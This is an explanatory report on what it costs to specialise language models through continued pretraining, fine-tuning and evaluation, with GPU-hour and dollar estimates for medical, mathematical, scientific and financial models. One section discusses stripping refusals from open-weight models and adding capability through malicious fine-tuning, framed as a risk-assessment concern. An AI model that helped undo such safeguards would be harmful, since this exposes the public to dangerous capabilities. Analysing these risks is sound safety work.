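# What it costs to specialise a language model: continued pretraining, expert data and evaluation

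## What specialising a model involves and what it is paid for in

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers so that the model assigns a high probability to the text that follows a given passage. Specialising a model means taking one already trained on many kinds of text and training it further to improve it in one field, such as medicine, chemistry or law. Universities and companies have done this since at least 2019, mostly for useful purposes.

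Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. If further training can turn a general model into a competent medical one, it might also turn one into a competent assistant in a field where such help is dangerous. How likely that is depends partly on how much it costs to specialise a model.

### From raw text to a general model

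A language model processes text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make later predictions a little better.

Few developers publish what this takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of developing the institute's model of the same name. The larger version has 32 billion parameters. Its pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and ran for about 44 days, first on 512 and then on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Two shorter stages followed, one on text chosen for its quality and one on long documents, and together took about two and a half days.

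A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning teaches it how to respond, using much less material than pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader or a checking program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call these stages post-training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a growing share of the improvement in general models comes from techniques applied after the initial training. For the large Olmo 3, post-training took about nine of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished model. Ettinger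 and colleagues estimate that the whole 56 days cost $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour).

### Training it further on one field

To specialise a language model, a developer starts with a general one, called the base model, and collects a large body of text from the field. The developer then resumes training the model to predict the next token, now on this text, which is called continued pretraining. The text doesn't need labels, so journal articles are suitable once a program has removed the clutter. Afterwards, the developer usually fine-tunes the model on questions and answers from the field.

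The two steps use very different amounts of text. For a comparison of methods on medical tasks in English, Spanish and Italian, Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, set aside 2.4 billion words for continued pretraining, 46 million for training on worked medical reasoning and 4 million for ordinary instruction examples. Their compute estimates are in almost exactly the same proportions.

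The practice is older than chatbots. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) took BERT, a Google model trained on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books, and trained it further on biomedical literature: 4.5 billion words of abstracts from the PubMed database and, in some versions, 13.5 billion words of full articles. The longest run of this further training, on the abstracts alone, took 23 days on eight V100 GPUs, or about 4,400 GPU-hours. Adapting the model afterwards to question answering took less than an hour on a single GPU. The resulting models beat the best earlier systems by 0.62 points at picking out the names of diseases, drugs and genes, 2.80 at extracting relations between them, and 12.24 at answering questions.

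A year later, *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) called the method domain-adaptive pretraining, a name that is still common, and tested whether its benefit depended on the subject of the text. The team trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on between 2 and 8 billion tokens from each of four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They then tested each adapted model on tasks from its own domain and from a different one. On a task about how chemicals and proteins interact, RoBERTa scored 81.9 without adaptation, 84.2 after training on biomedical papers and 79.4 after training on product reviews. So more training was not enough by itself, although on both computer science tasks even a model adapted to news did slightly better than the original.

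The extra training also helped more when the field was further from RoBERTa's original training text. On one computer science task the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4, while on a news task, which was close to that text, it stayed at 93.9. Base models are now trained on far more text. The collection used for the large Olmo 3 is more than a hundred times the size of RoBERTa's, so presumably fewer fields are far from what such a model has been trained on.

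### Text, compute, experts and tests

A specialised model costs its developer four things: domain text, compute, expert labour and evaluation.

The developer needs a large amount of domain text that it can obtain and clean. Meeting this need is fairly easy in English-language medicine. For Italian, Ferrazzi and colleagues found only 140 million words in the public collection they used. They added scientific papers and 125 million words of emergency-department notes from a hospital to reach 405 million.

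Expert labour goes into expert-curated data, which is training or test material that people qualified in the field wrote, selected, corrected or graded. Even an undemanding domain needs some human checking. For the phone-call summarising model in *DACP* (2025), human reviewers evaluated and refined machine-written answers to build a set of 84,585 fine-tuning examples. In medicine the reviewers would have to be clinicians.

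Evaluation means testing whether the training worked. It takes chips as well as people. Ettinger and colleagues spent two days on supervised fine-tuning, including about half a day evaluating, merging and confirming candidate models. In hazardous fields, evaluators often cannot test a capability directly, so they use a proxy benchmark, a set of harmless questions meant to track it.

Compute is the easiest of the four to estimate. The usual rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

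C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens the model trains on, and C the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. *CWM* (2025) explains the six. Running a token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another within a passage, which is a small part of the total unless the passages are very long.

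To get from operations to a bill, divide by what one chip completes in an hour:

GPU-hours ≈ 6 × N × D ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. Around 40% is normal for a well-run job. Ettinger and colleagues report 41% for the large Olmo 3 model. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) reports 42.3% for a medical model trained on older chips.

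The Olmo 3 figures provide a check on the rule. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations. With an H100's peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, the rule predicts about 720,000 GPU-hours. The days and chip counts in the published account imply about 980,000, including crashes and restarts. An estimate within about a third of the actual figure is accurate enough for most arguments about cost.

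Specialisation involves far fewer tokens. The phone-call project assembled 50 billion for continued pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, training a model of the same size on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 GPU-hours and cost $3,600 at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

That covers one run that works the first time, and developers usually need more. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the GPU-hours used to develop the whole Olmo 3 family, excluding synthetic data generation, and found that 82% of the 8.34 million went on experiments, comparisons and failed runs. The total was about five times what the final runs used. The share was highest, at 97.5%, for midtraining and data mixing, the work most like continued pretraining. This multiplier does not fit every project, because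 the Allen Institute was searching for a recipe, and a developer who copies a published one skips much of that search.

The simple sum also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because most of the compute goes to generating answers. The reasoning version of the large Olmo 3 produced answers averaging over 10,000 tokens. The preference tuning and reinforcement learning specific to that version took about 97,000 GPU-hours, compared with 7,000 for all the separate post-training of the version that answers directly. Smaller projects show the same pattern. For the Cantonese models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning combined.

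### Forgetting

The same parameters hold everything a model has learned, so changes that improve its cardiology may make it worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces its study to at least 1989. The usual defence is replay, which mixes the domain text with some general text like that the model first learned from.

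How much general text to mix in is unsettled. *Reading the News* (2026), which adapts models to Swedish journalism, cites earlier work in which a share as small as 1% reduced forgetting. The phone-call project in *DACP* used 50%. *EvoLM* (2025) tested several mixes on small models, each totalling 50 billion tokens, and found 1.6 billion tokens of general text too little and 16 billion too much. It puts the best amount at around 5%. That figure seems to be a share of the 160 billion tokens used in the original pretraining, because its later mixes contain 8 billion tokens of general text, which is 5% of 160 billion but 16% of 50 billion.

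The share of general text in the training mix directly affects the cost. An even split doubles the compute needed for a given amount of domain text, while a 1% share of general text adds almost nothing. Replay may recover some of this expense. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites an experiment by Kotha and Liang in which it made training on the target data up to twice as efficient. Many open-weight models come without their training data, so a developer may have to use a public collection of general text instead. One fixed share also doesn't suit a whole run. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that forgetting varies between capabilities and changes as training proceeds. Its method adds general text where and when forgetting appears, and it matches or beats fixed mixes tuned in advance, which should save some trial runs.

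Leaving out continued pretraining avoids most of the forgetting, but in the *EvoLM* experiments, fine-tuning on a domain gave poorer results without enough continued pretraining beforehand. Adding reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning could make those results even worse.

### Removing refusals and adding capability

Developers usually train a model to decline certain requests before they release it. A downstream actor, meaning a person or organisation that modifies a model someone else trained and released, may want to undo that training. Refusal removal stops the model declining, which exposes what it already knows but teaches it nothing new. A capability gain is an increase in what the model can do in a field. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, treated refusal removal and capability gains as separate threats when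 OpenAI was deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss.

A higher test score can reflect fewer refusals rather than new knowledge. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero on one free-response biology test because it refused to answer, so a version that answered could score much higher without having learned anything. Wallace and colleagues attribute their modified model's higher biology scores partly to its no longer refusing and partly to real gains.

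Removing refusals and adding capability call for different assumptions when deciding whether to publish weights. Versions of many open-weight models with refusals removed already circulate, so a cautious developer has to assume that refusals will not last. The risk then depends on what the model already knows and what a downstream actor could afford to add. Tests of the model with its refusals removed give a fair picture of that risk if adding capability is expensive, but understate it if adding capability is cheap. The developer cannot recall the copies after publication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider its potential for harm after malicious fine-tuning.

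The cost of specialising a model also determines how much data filtering is worth. Filtering removes chosen subject matter from the training text before a model is trained, and it protects only as far as that knowledge is hard to put back. The Singapore document cites a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the removed material as safeguards added after pretraining did. This resistance makes relearning more expensive, but a large enough budget could still cover it.

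Published work supports three views of how much specialisation costs. The first is that it is expensive, with the bills for medical and scientific models as evidence. The second is that it adds little to a strong general model, so the base model's abilities matter far more than the price of extra training. The third is that it is becoming cheap, so costs reported even a few years ago overstate what a downstream actor would have to pay now.

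## The case that specialisation is expensive: the bills of medical and scientific models

The view that specialisation is expensive rests mainly on developers' reports of what they spent. A few have published enough detail for others to work out the total cost, mostly for models in medicine, mathematics and the natural sciences.

On this view, fine-tuning uses too little text to teach a model a whole field, so a developer who wants real competence has to do continued pretraining on tens of billions of tokens. For a large model, that takes a cluster of chips that most organisations don't own. Two well-documented medical models took about 42,000 and 112,000 GPU-hours. They beat their base model by only a few points on most tests, and a developer who uses less compute should expect smaller gains.

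The GPU-hour figures in this argument are well supported. Their cost in money is less certain, and the chips may have been one of the smaller expenses.

### Two medical models built on Llama 2

EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, released Meditron-70B in November 2023, building it on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Hernández Cano and colleagues assembled 48.1 billion tokens for continued pretraining. About 42 billion came from the full text of 5 million medical papers, and 5.65 billion from the abstracts of 16 million papers whose full text was not openly available. Another 113 million came from 46,469 clinical guidelines. The team collected these from 16 sources, such as the World Health Organization, and wrote a separate scraping program for each source. The last 420 million tokens were general text, included to limit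 how much the model forgot of its earlier training.

The training ran for 332 hours, just under two weeks, on 128 A100 chips, a total of 42,496 GPU-hours. The chips belonged to a campus cluster intended mainly for many small jobs. A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip during training, so the team split each copy across 64. They also had to extend Nvidia's training software to work with Llama 2.

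With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 averaged 60.8% over five medical tests and Meditron-70B averaged 63.3%. More than half of that gain came from PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. Llama 2's score on PubMedQA varied by several points depending on which examples were used. The team then fine-tuned both models on training questions for the tests: 10,178 from MedQA (in the style of the US medical licensing exam), 159,669 from MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and 200,000 machine-generated ones for PubMedQA. Meditron-70B still scored higher, by 1.8 points when the models answered directly and by 2.8 when they reasoned through each question five times and the majority answer was used.

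The 2.5-point gain took about 17,000 GPU-hours per point. After 31 billion tokens, about two-thirds of the run, the average had risen by only 0.7 points, and the other 1.8 came in the last third. Part of the late jump may be due to the training schedule, which makes smaller adjustments towards the end, and a developer who planned a shorter run would have scheduled it differently. Even so, a developer who ran out of money at 31 billion tokens would have gained very little on these tests.

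Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked on a larger scale in *Me-LLaMA*. They also started from Llama 2, training the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions on 129 billion tokens from 15.5 million abstracts, 3.1 million papers, 2.9 million clinical notes from hospital records, and general text. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 700 hours on 160 A100 GPUs in a University of Florida supercomputer, or about 112,000 GPU-hours.

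A good part of that went on non-medical text. The team mixed 15 parts biomedical text with 1 part clinical and 4 parts general, which would make about 26 billion general tokens, although their overview diagram gives 32 billion. Depending on which figure is right, the general text took 22,000 to 28,000 GPU-hours, more than half of Meditron-70B's entire run. Xie and colleagues think this was worth it. They report that the Meditron models, trained with 1% general text, lost about 1% on general tasks, while their own models improved on both general and medical tasks.

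After continued pretraining, the team did instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, on 214,595 samples, including patient conversations, medical flash cards and summaries of papers. Each of the three passes through the data took about 70 hours on 8 A100s, for a total of 1,680 GPU-hours. Continued pretraining used about 67 times as many. For instruction tuning the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Updating the whole model would have made the ratio somewhat smaller.

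Instruction tuning, the cheap stage, raised MedQA scores more than continued pretraining did, but much of its gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in a form the marking program can read. Xie and colleagues tested the models after each stage without giving them any examples. Llama 2 70B scored 0.5%, the version after continued pretraining 28.1% and the version after instruction tuning 52.3%. The 13-billion-parameter model stayed at zero through continued pretraining and then rose to 42.7% after instruction tuning. MedQA is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing should get at least 20%, so a model that scores zero is probably not answering in a readable form.

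The experiment also didn't test Llama 2 with the same instruction tuning and no continued pretraining, which would have shown how much the continued pretraining contributed. Two other models are partial substitutes. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B, a general assistant, scored 37.6% on MedQA. AlpaCare-13B, which another group made from Llama 2 13B by medical instruction tuning alone, scored 30.4%, compared with 42.7% for the Me-LLaMA model of the same size. However, AlpaCare's developers used only 52,000 samples, so continued pretraining may not account for the whole twelve-point gap.

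Fine-tuning every model on each test's own training questions removes most of the format problem, so the comparison gives a better idea of what the 112,000 GPU-hours achieved. After this fine-tuning, Me-LLaMA 70B scored 62.3% on MedQA, compared with 59.8% for Llama 2 70B. The gains were larger on some other tasks. The score rose from 45.8 to 54.4 out of 100 for sorting medical transcripts into categories, and from 44.7 to 56.6 for judging whether one biomedical statement follows from another.

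Xie and colleagues advise developers with limited resources to put instruction tuning first. Of the six earlier open medical models they list, only PMC-LLaMA had gone through both stages, and they suggest that the cost of pretraining was the reason. This is decent evidence that the price put developers off at the time, whether or not the pretraining was worth paying for.

### From tokens to dollars

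Neither team published a cost in dollars, but the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D makes it possible to estimate one. For Meditron-70B:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (48.1 × 10^9) ≈ 2.02 × 10^22 FLOPs

An A100 can complete at most 312 trillion operations per second. At the 42.3% utilisation that Hernández Cano and colleagues report, it completes about 132 trillion per second, or 4.75 × 10^17 per hour:

2.02 × 10^22 ÷ (4.75 × 10^17) ≈ 42,500 GPU-hours

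The reported figure is 42,496. This match is limited evidence, because the team used the same rule to calculate their utilisation from a speed of 40,200 tokens per second. At that speed, 48.1 billion tokens take 332 hours, exactly the run length they report, so the figure seems to include no time for crashes and restarts.

Me-LLaMA is a fairer test because it was trained on a different cluster. The rule gives 5.4 × 10^22 operations for the 70-billion-parameter model. At Meditron's utilisation, that would take about 114,000 GPU-hours, close to the reported figure of about 112,000.

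For the price, the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 will do as a starting point. It dates from 2025 and applies to the H100, a newer chip than the A100, so the operations have to be converted into H100-hours. With a peak of about 10^15 operations per second and the 41% utilisation of the Olmo 3 run, an H100 completes about 1.48 × 10^18 operations per hour:

2.02 × 10^22 ÷ (1.48 × 10^18) ≈ 13,700 GPU-hours

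13,700 × $2 ≈ $27,000

The cost is proportional to the rental price. It would be about $55,000 at $4 an hour and about $14,000 at $1. The same calculation for Me-LLaMA 70B gives about 37,000 H100-hours and $73,000. Its instruction tuning would cost less than $3,400 even if an A100 rented for as much as an H100.

The case that specialisation is expensive looks weak for models of this size if it rests on the price of renting chips, since a small company or an ordinary research grant could cover either bill. The case is stronger if it includes what a developer needs besides money. The model has to be spread over dozens of chips with fast connections between them, so renting one chip for 13,700 hours would not work. The developer also needs people who can keep those chips busy, and the 41% and 42.3% used in these calculations come from teams that were good at it.

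### Minerva and Llemma

Two earlier projects in mathematics show larger gains than the medical ones. The first was Google's Minerva, described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The team started from PaLM, Google's general model, in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They collected 38.5 billion tokens of web pages and scientific preprints containing mathematics. Much of their work went into keeping the formatting that makes equations readable, which cleaning programs usually strip out.

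On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the largest PaLM solved 8.8% and the largest Minerva 33.6%. Even the smallest Minerva solved 14.1%, more than the largest PaLM, a general model about sixty times its size. This is good evidence that specialisation could once achieve what a much larger general model did not. The gain was much smaller on GSM8k, a set of simpler word problems, where the largest PaLM already solved 56.5% and the extra training added only 2.3 points.

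The smallest of the three versions was trained on 164 billion tokens, the middle one on 109 billion and the largest on 26 billion. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the largest as "highly undertrained" compared with the others. Even so, its training took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, four times as many as Meditron-70B needed for 48.1 billion tokens, because every token passes through 540 billion parameters. Training it on 164 billion tokens would have taken more than six times as many operations. The team doesn't explain the choice, but cost is the likely reason.

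Google did not release Minerva. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, built an open equivalent from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on code. They assembled 55 billion tokens: 29 billion of scientific papers, 15 billion of mathematical web pages and 11 billion of mathematical code. Training on these raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 12.2% to 25.0% on MATH and from 29.6% to 51.5% on GSM8k. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5% to 18.0% on MATH, ahead of the smallest Minerva.

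Llemma shows that estimates can be much too low if they assume an efficient run. Training the larger model on 50 billion tokens took about 47,000 A100-hours. The rule gives 1.02 × 10^22 operations, which would have taken about 21,500 A100-hours at Meditron's utilisation. The team used more than twice as many, which implies a utilisation of around 19%. This may be partly because their chips had half the memory of EPFL's. A less experienced group, or one with worse hardware, could easily do no better.

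The smaller model also ran into trouble, and the team ended its training after 42,000 of a planned 48,000 steps, when its error measure stopped producing valid numbers. They suspected unstable training or faulty hardware. At 4 million tokens per step, the model had seen about 170 billion tokens, so the 200 billion they report appears to be the planned total. The run took about 23,000 A100-hours. The team did not have the budget to test whether a change they had made to the smaller model would harm the larger one, so they left it out of the larger model.

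### Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro

More recent scientific models have been trained on far more data. Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1 in 2025 after continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as were used for Meditron-70B (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Intern-S1*). More than 2.5 trillion of those tokens came from scientific fields, particularly mathematics, physics, chemistry, and the life, earth and materials sciences.

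Their reason for spending so much is probably the best argument that specialisation is expensive. They found that open models' scores had risen quickly on popular tests, such as competition mathematics, but not on three tests in chemistry and materials science. They put this down to the scarcity of text in those fields. If they are right, a developer who needs a model for a neglected science has to pay for the data rather than wait for a better general model. The comparison stops in mid-2025 and covers only three scientific tests, so it is suggestive at best.

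Scientific material makes up only about 2% of what a web crawl collects for these fields. The team had a strong language model label a sample of pages, trained small classifiers on the labels, and ran them over the rest, which raised the share to about 50%. Scientific papers came mostly as PDF files, which are hard to turn into clean text when they contain equations. The programs that handle equations well ran 20 times slower than the basic one, so the team used them only on the pages that needed them, about 5% of pages in archived libraries and 3% of pages in PDFs from the web.

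If the fast program takes one unit of time per page, the slow one takes 20. Running the fast one on every page and the slow one on 5% of pages takes an average of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per page, a tenth of the time needed to run the slow one on everything. But the team had to study how each program fails before they could build this system. Even then, they discarded about a fifth of the tokens from archived libraries and half of the material from web PDFs.

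Intern-S1's base model was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only some of its parameters, about 22 billion of the 235 billion. The compute rule should use the smaller number:

6 × (22 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOPs

This is about 33 times Meditron-70B's total, and more than half of what it took to pretrain the large Olmo 3 from scratch. On the same assumptions as before, it comes to about 450,000 H100-hours and $900,000. The estimate is rough because the team used low-precision arithmetic, which runs faster, while mixture-of-experts models tend to use their chips less efficiently. Bai and colleagues give no GPU-hours in their main account to check it against. The estimate also excludes a later stage on images and text, with another 250 billion tokens, and the reinforcement learning on more than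 1,000 kinds of task.

The finished model scored 83.4 on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, compared with 75.8 for the general Qwen3 model. On MatBench, a test on the properties of materials, it scored 75.0 and Qwen3 scored 52.1. These gains come from the whole training programme, so the contribution of the 5 trillion tokens alone is unknown.

Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-S1-Pro*, expanded Intern-S1 to one trillion parameters by adding experts, and trained the result on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images. About 270 billion of these tokens were captions that other models wrote for figures in scientific papers, because the original captions rarely describe what the picture shows. Each token still passes through about 22 billion parameters, so making the model four times larger didn't make training four times more expensive. The team reports that training efficiency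 fell by about 20%.

The results are mixed. On SciReasoner, a collection of tasks from ten scientific benchmarks, Intern-S1-Pro scored 55.5, compared with 14.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's general model at the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on tests of microscopy and of scientific figures. Intern-S1-Pro improved on its predecessor's scores, from 51.0 to 74.8 on a test about small molecules and from 44.3 to 52.7 on the test of scientific figures, but scored slightly lower on the four other scientific tests that appear in both models' reports. The two teams may have run those tests differently, so the small drops may not reflect a real decline.

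Zou and colleagues compared Intern-S1-Pro with a smaller specialised model that had learned from the same underlying biological data. Across 21 tasks, the smaller model averaged 39.2 and Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5. The same data apparently produced better results in a larger, more capable model, so a developer who saves money by choosing a small base may lose some of the data's value. However, the team had reworded the data for the larger model, which could explain part of the difference.

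The table lists the models by date. The operations are estimates from the compute rule, based on the number of parameters active for each token. A dash means the developers' main account of training gives no GPU-hours. The last column shows the base model's score on one test, followed by the specialised model's. For Me-LLaMA, both models were fine-tuned on the test's training questions before being scored.

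| Model | Year | Base model | Tokens in continued pretraining | Estimated FLOPs | Reported A100-hours | Example of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 2022 | PaLM 8B | 164 billion | 8.5 × 10^21 | – | MATH: 1.5 → 14.1 |
| Minerva 62B | 2022 | PaLM 62B | 109 billion | 4.1 × 10^22 | – | MATH: 4.4 → 27.6 |
| Minerva 540B | 2022 | PaLM 540B | 26 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | – | MATH: 8.8 → 33.6 |
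| Llemma 7B | 2023 | Code Llama 7B | about 170 billion | 7.1 × 10^21 | 23,000 | MATH: 4.5 → 18.0 |
| Llemma 34B | 2023 | Code Llama 34B | 50 billion | 1.0 × 10^22 | 47,000 | MATH: 12.2 → 25.0 |
| Meditron-70B | 2023 | Llama 2 70B | 48.1 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | 42,496 | Five medical tests: 60.8 → 63.3 |
| Me-LLaMA 70B | 2024 | Llama 2 70B | 129 billion | 5.4 × 10^22 | about 112,000 | MedQA: 59.8 → 62.3 |
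| Intern-S1 | 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 5 trillion | 6.6 × 10^23 | – | ChemBench: 75.8 → 83.4 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 2026 | Intern-S1 | 6 trillion | 7.9 × 10^23 | – | Small molecules: 51.0 → 74.8 |

The compute used to specialise a model is a poor guide to how much the model improves. The two Llemma models gained about 13 points on MATH with less compute than either medical model used, while the medical models gained two or three points on their tests. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but the pattern fits the idea that further training helps most where the base model starts out weak, as Code Llama did in mathematics.

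### What the bills leave out

The GPU-hours in these reports mostly cover one successful run. Some of the rest can be estimated for Meditron. Before training the large model, Hernández Cano and colleagues tried six mixtures of text on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and one of these runs seems to have produced the released Meditron-7B. The mixtures total about 244 billion tokens. If each run covered its mixture once, at the same utilisation as the large run, the six took about 21,600 A100-hours, which would add about half to the 42,496 reported.

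Some of this work brought no improvement. Adding 10 billion tokens of computer code to one mixture lowered the average score by about 7 points. For another mixture, the team asked doctors to rate the signs of a good paper, such as the type of study, and repeated the better papers more often. That mixture did no better than the plain collection of papers, so the team got nothing usable from the doctors' time.

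In preliminary work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Bai and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens under three schedules to decide how many tokens the main model should process between weight updates. By the compute rule, choosing this one setting took between 1.6 and 1.8 × 10^22 operations, most of the compute used to train the medical model Meditron-70B. That figure excludes the compute used to have language models label web pages and read PDFs.

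How much these costs matter to later developers depends on what the first one publishes. EPFL released the models, the training code and the programs that rebuild the corpus, and Azerbayev and colleagues released their data as well. That spares the developer of another medical or mathematical model most of the trial runs. In a field without a published recipe, the multiplier of about five from Olmo 3 is probably a better guide to the cost.

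None of the bills include staff. The Meditron paper has 20 authors, the Me-LLaMA paper has 18, and the Intern-S1 report has more than a hundred. If each Meditron author spent just one month on the project, those 20 months of skilled work would almost certainly cost more than the $27,000 chip rental. Skilled people are also harder to hire than chips are to rent. The Meditron team had to collect and clean the corpus, adapt the training software and keep 128 chips working together for two weeks, and few people can do all of that.

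The developers also paid nothing for the text, which other people had written. Meditron's corpus draws on about 21 million papers and abstracts, and Xie and colleagues used 2.9 million notes that hospital staff wrote while treating patients. These bills would have been higher without free text, which not every field has. The clinical notes were available only to researchers who had signed an agreement on their use, and only half of Meditron's 16 guideline sources allowed the team to redistribute their text.

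Even after this spending, EPFL advises against using Meditron in medical applications without extensive further adaptation and testing, including randomised controlled trials. A trial with patients could easily cost more than everything else in the project. Whether a downstream actor would need comparable testing depends on how much the model's errors matter to them.

The largest cost these figures omit is that of the base model. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama had already been trained on 500 billion tokens of code on top of Llama 2's original training, ten times what the Llemma team then added. Meditron-70B's continued pretraining took about 2% as many operations as pretraining the large Olmo 3. Meta and Alibaba paid for the bases of all the models in the table except Google's, then released them for free. A downstream developer also gets the base for free, so omitting it understates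 what specialised models cost society as a whole, but not what they cost that developer.

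## The case that specialisation adds little to a strong general model

General models already train on much of the public text about medicine, science and finance. On this view, continued pretraining on a field's published literature mostly repeats what the base model has already learned. The base model's developer has already paid for that knowledge, and a developer who then uses tens of thousands of GPU-hours to specialise the model gains a point or two on a test, or nothing. The large sums spent on medical models would then be a poor guide to the cost of making a model competent in medicine.

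The evidence that specialisation adds little is good where the extra training text is published papers. It is much weaker for hospital records, which the developers of general models mostly can't get.

### BloombergGPT

The financial data company Bloomberg announced a 50-billion-parameter model for finance in March 2023. It trained the model from scratch, so it paid for general abilities as well as financial ones (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). The training used about 80% of a dataset with 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. It took 512 A100 chips about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 GPU-hours, fifteen times as many as Meditron-70B took.

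*FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a competing open project, estimated that training Bloomberg's model cost about $3 million, based on 1.3 million GPU-hours at $2.30 each. But 1.3 million GPU-hours was Bloomberg's budget, and the final run used only half of it, which would cost $1.5 million at the same rate. A second paper from the project, also called *FinGPT* (2023), used the lower number of hours and a higher hourly price, and estimated $2.67 million.

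BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than the open general models of the time. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of OpenAI's general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* The last column of the table shows results for a much smaller model that other researchers had trained for that one task.

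| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or asset | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions about figures in company reports | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

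GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. Financial training probably doesn't explain that exception, because GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, scored 61.0 on the same task.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or cost, but it almost certainly cost far more to train than BloombergGPT. It had also been post-trained to answer questions, while BloombergGPT had only been trained to predict text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that general training is a cheaper way to produce financial ability. But Bloomberg's customers could soon rent a model that did better on most of these tasks than the one Bloomberg had paid to build.

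Specialising for one narrow task was still worthwhile in 2023, when small models trained on labelled examples beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on headlines and names.

### Medical models against their own bases

Comparing GPT-4 with BloombergGPT cannot show what the financial text contributed, because the two models differed in too many other ways. Comparing a specialised model with its own base is more informative, since the two differ only in the further training. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* for seven medical language models, including Meditron-70B, and two that also process images.

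The team gave the language models 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, from medical exams, research abstracts and the medical subjects in a general knowledge test. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and the best layout often differs between models, so they chose prompts separately for each model. They generated ten layouts at random, varying details such as capital letters and punctuation, and added one of their own. They paired each layout with each of ten sets of three worked examples, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on a separate set of up to 500 questions. Where a medical model's developers had recommended a layout, the team kept it and chose only the examples.

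They also checked whether chance could explain each difference. A program drew a new set of questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and subtracted the general model's score from the medical model's. It did this 10,000 times. The medical model won if the middle 95% of the differences were all above zero, and lost if they were all below. Any other result counted as a tie.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Meditron-70B won none of its 13 comparisons, tied nine and lost four. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that won more often than it lost in both settings, with and without worked examples, and its scores were fairly low.

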